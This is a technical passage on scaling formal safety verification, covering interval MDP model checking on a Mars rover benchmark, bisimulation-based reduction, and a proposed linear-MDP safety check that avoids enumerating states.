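A small number of unknown weights makes estimation easier, but the verifier still has to propagate the worst case through the states. The largest model in the experiments by Schnitzer and colleagues, a Mars rover on a 125 × 125 grid, has 1,749,083 states, about 9.6 million transitions and six parameters. Computing the refined intervals took 2,306 seconds, of which 2,195 (about 95%) went into solving the resulting interval MDP, a step whose running time depends on the size of the state space. Constructing the model, including all work on the parameters, took less than two minutes.

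A state space of that size corresponds to fewer than 21 yes-or-no variables. Forty such variables would give about a trillion states. Hashemi and colleagues reduce interval MDPs by merging states that behave alike, using a form of bisimulation that preserves all PCTL properties. Their algorithms take time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the number of uncertain branches. In a case study, they find that large models can have little branching and that merging shrinks them substantially. Schnitzer and colleagues propose combining their method with such abstractions in future work.

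The rover and the other benchmarks are also favourable because the researchers generated the data from the parametric model itself, so the assumed form was correct by construction. The results show that the computation is feasible at this scale, but not that anyone can write down adequate base models for a complex AI system.

The regressions in the linear MDP check need values only at the next states that occur in the data, so its running time depends on the number of transitions, features, actions and automaton states, not on |S|. It can therefore run on systems far too large for a model checker, provided that the features are right and the data cover the policy. No comparable safety check based on a linear MDP appears to have been published.
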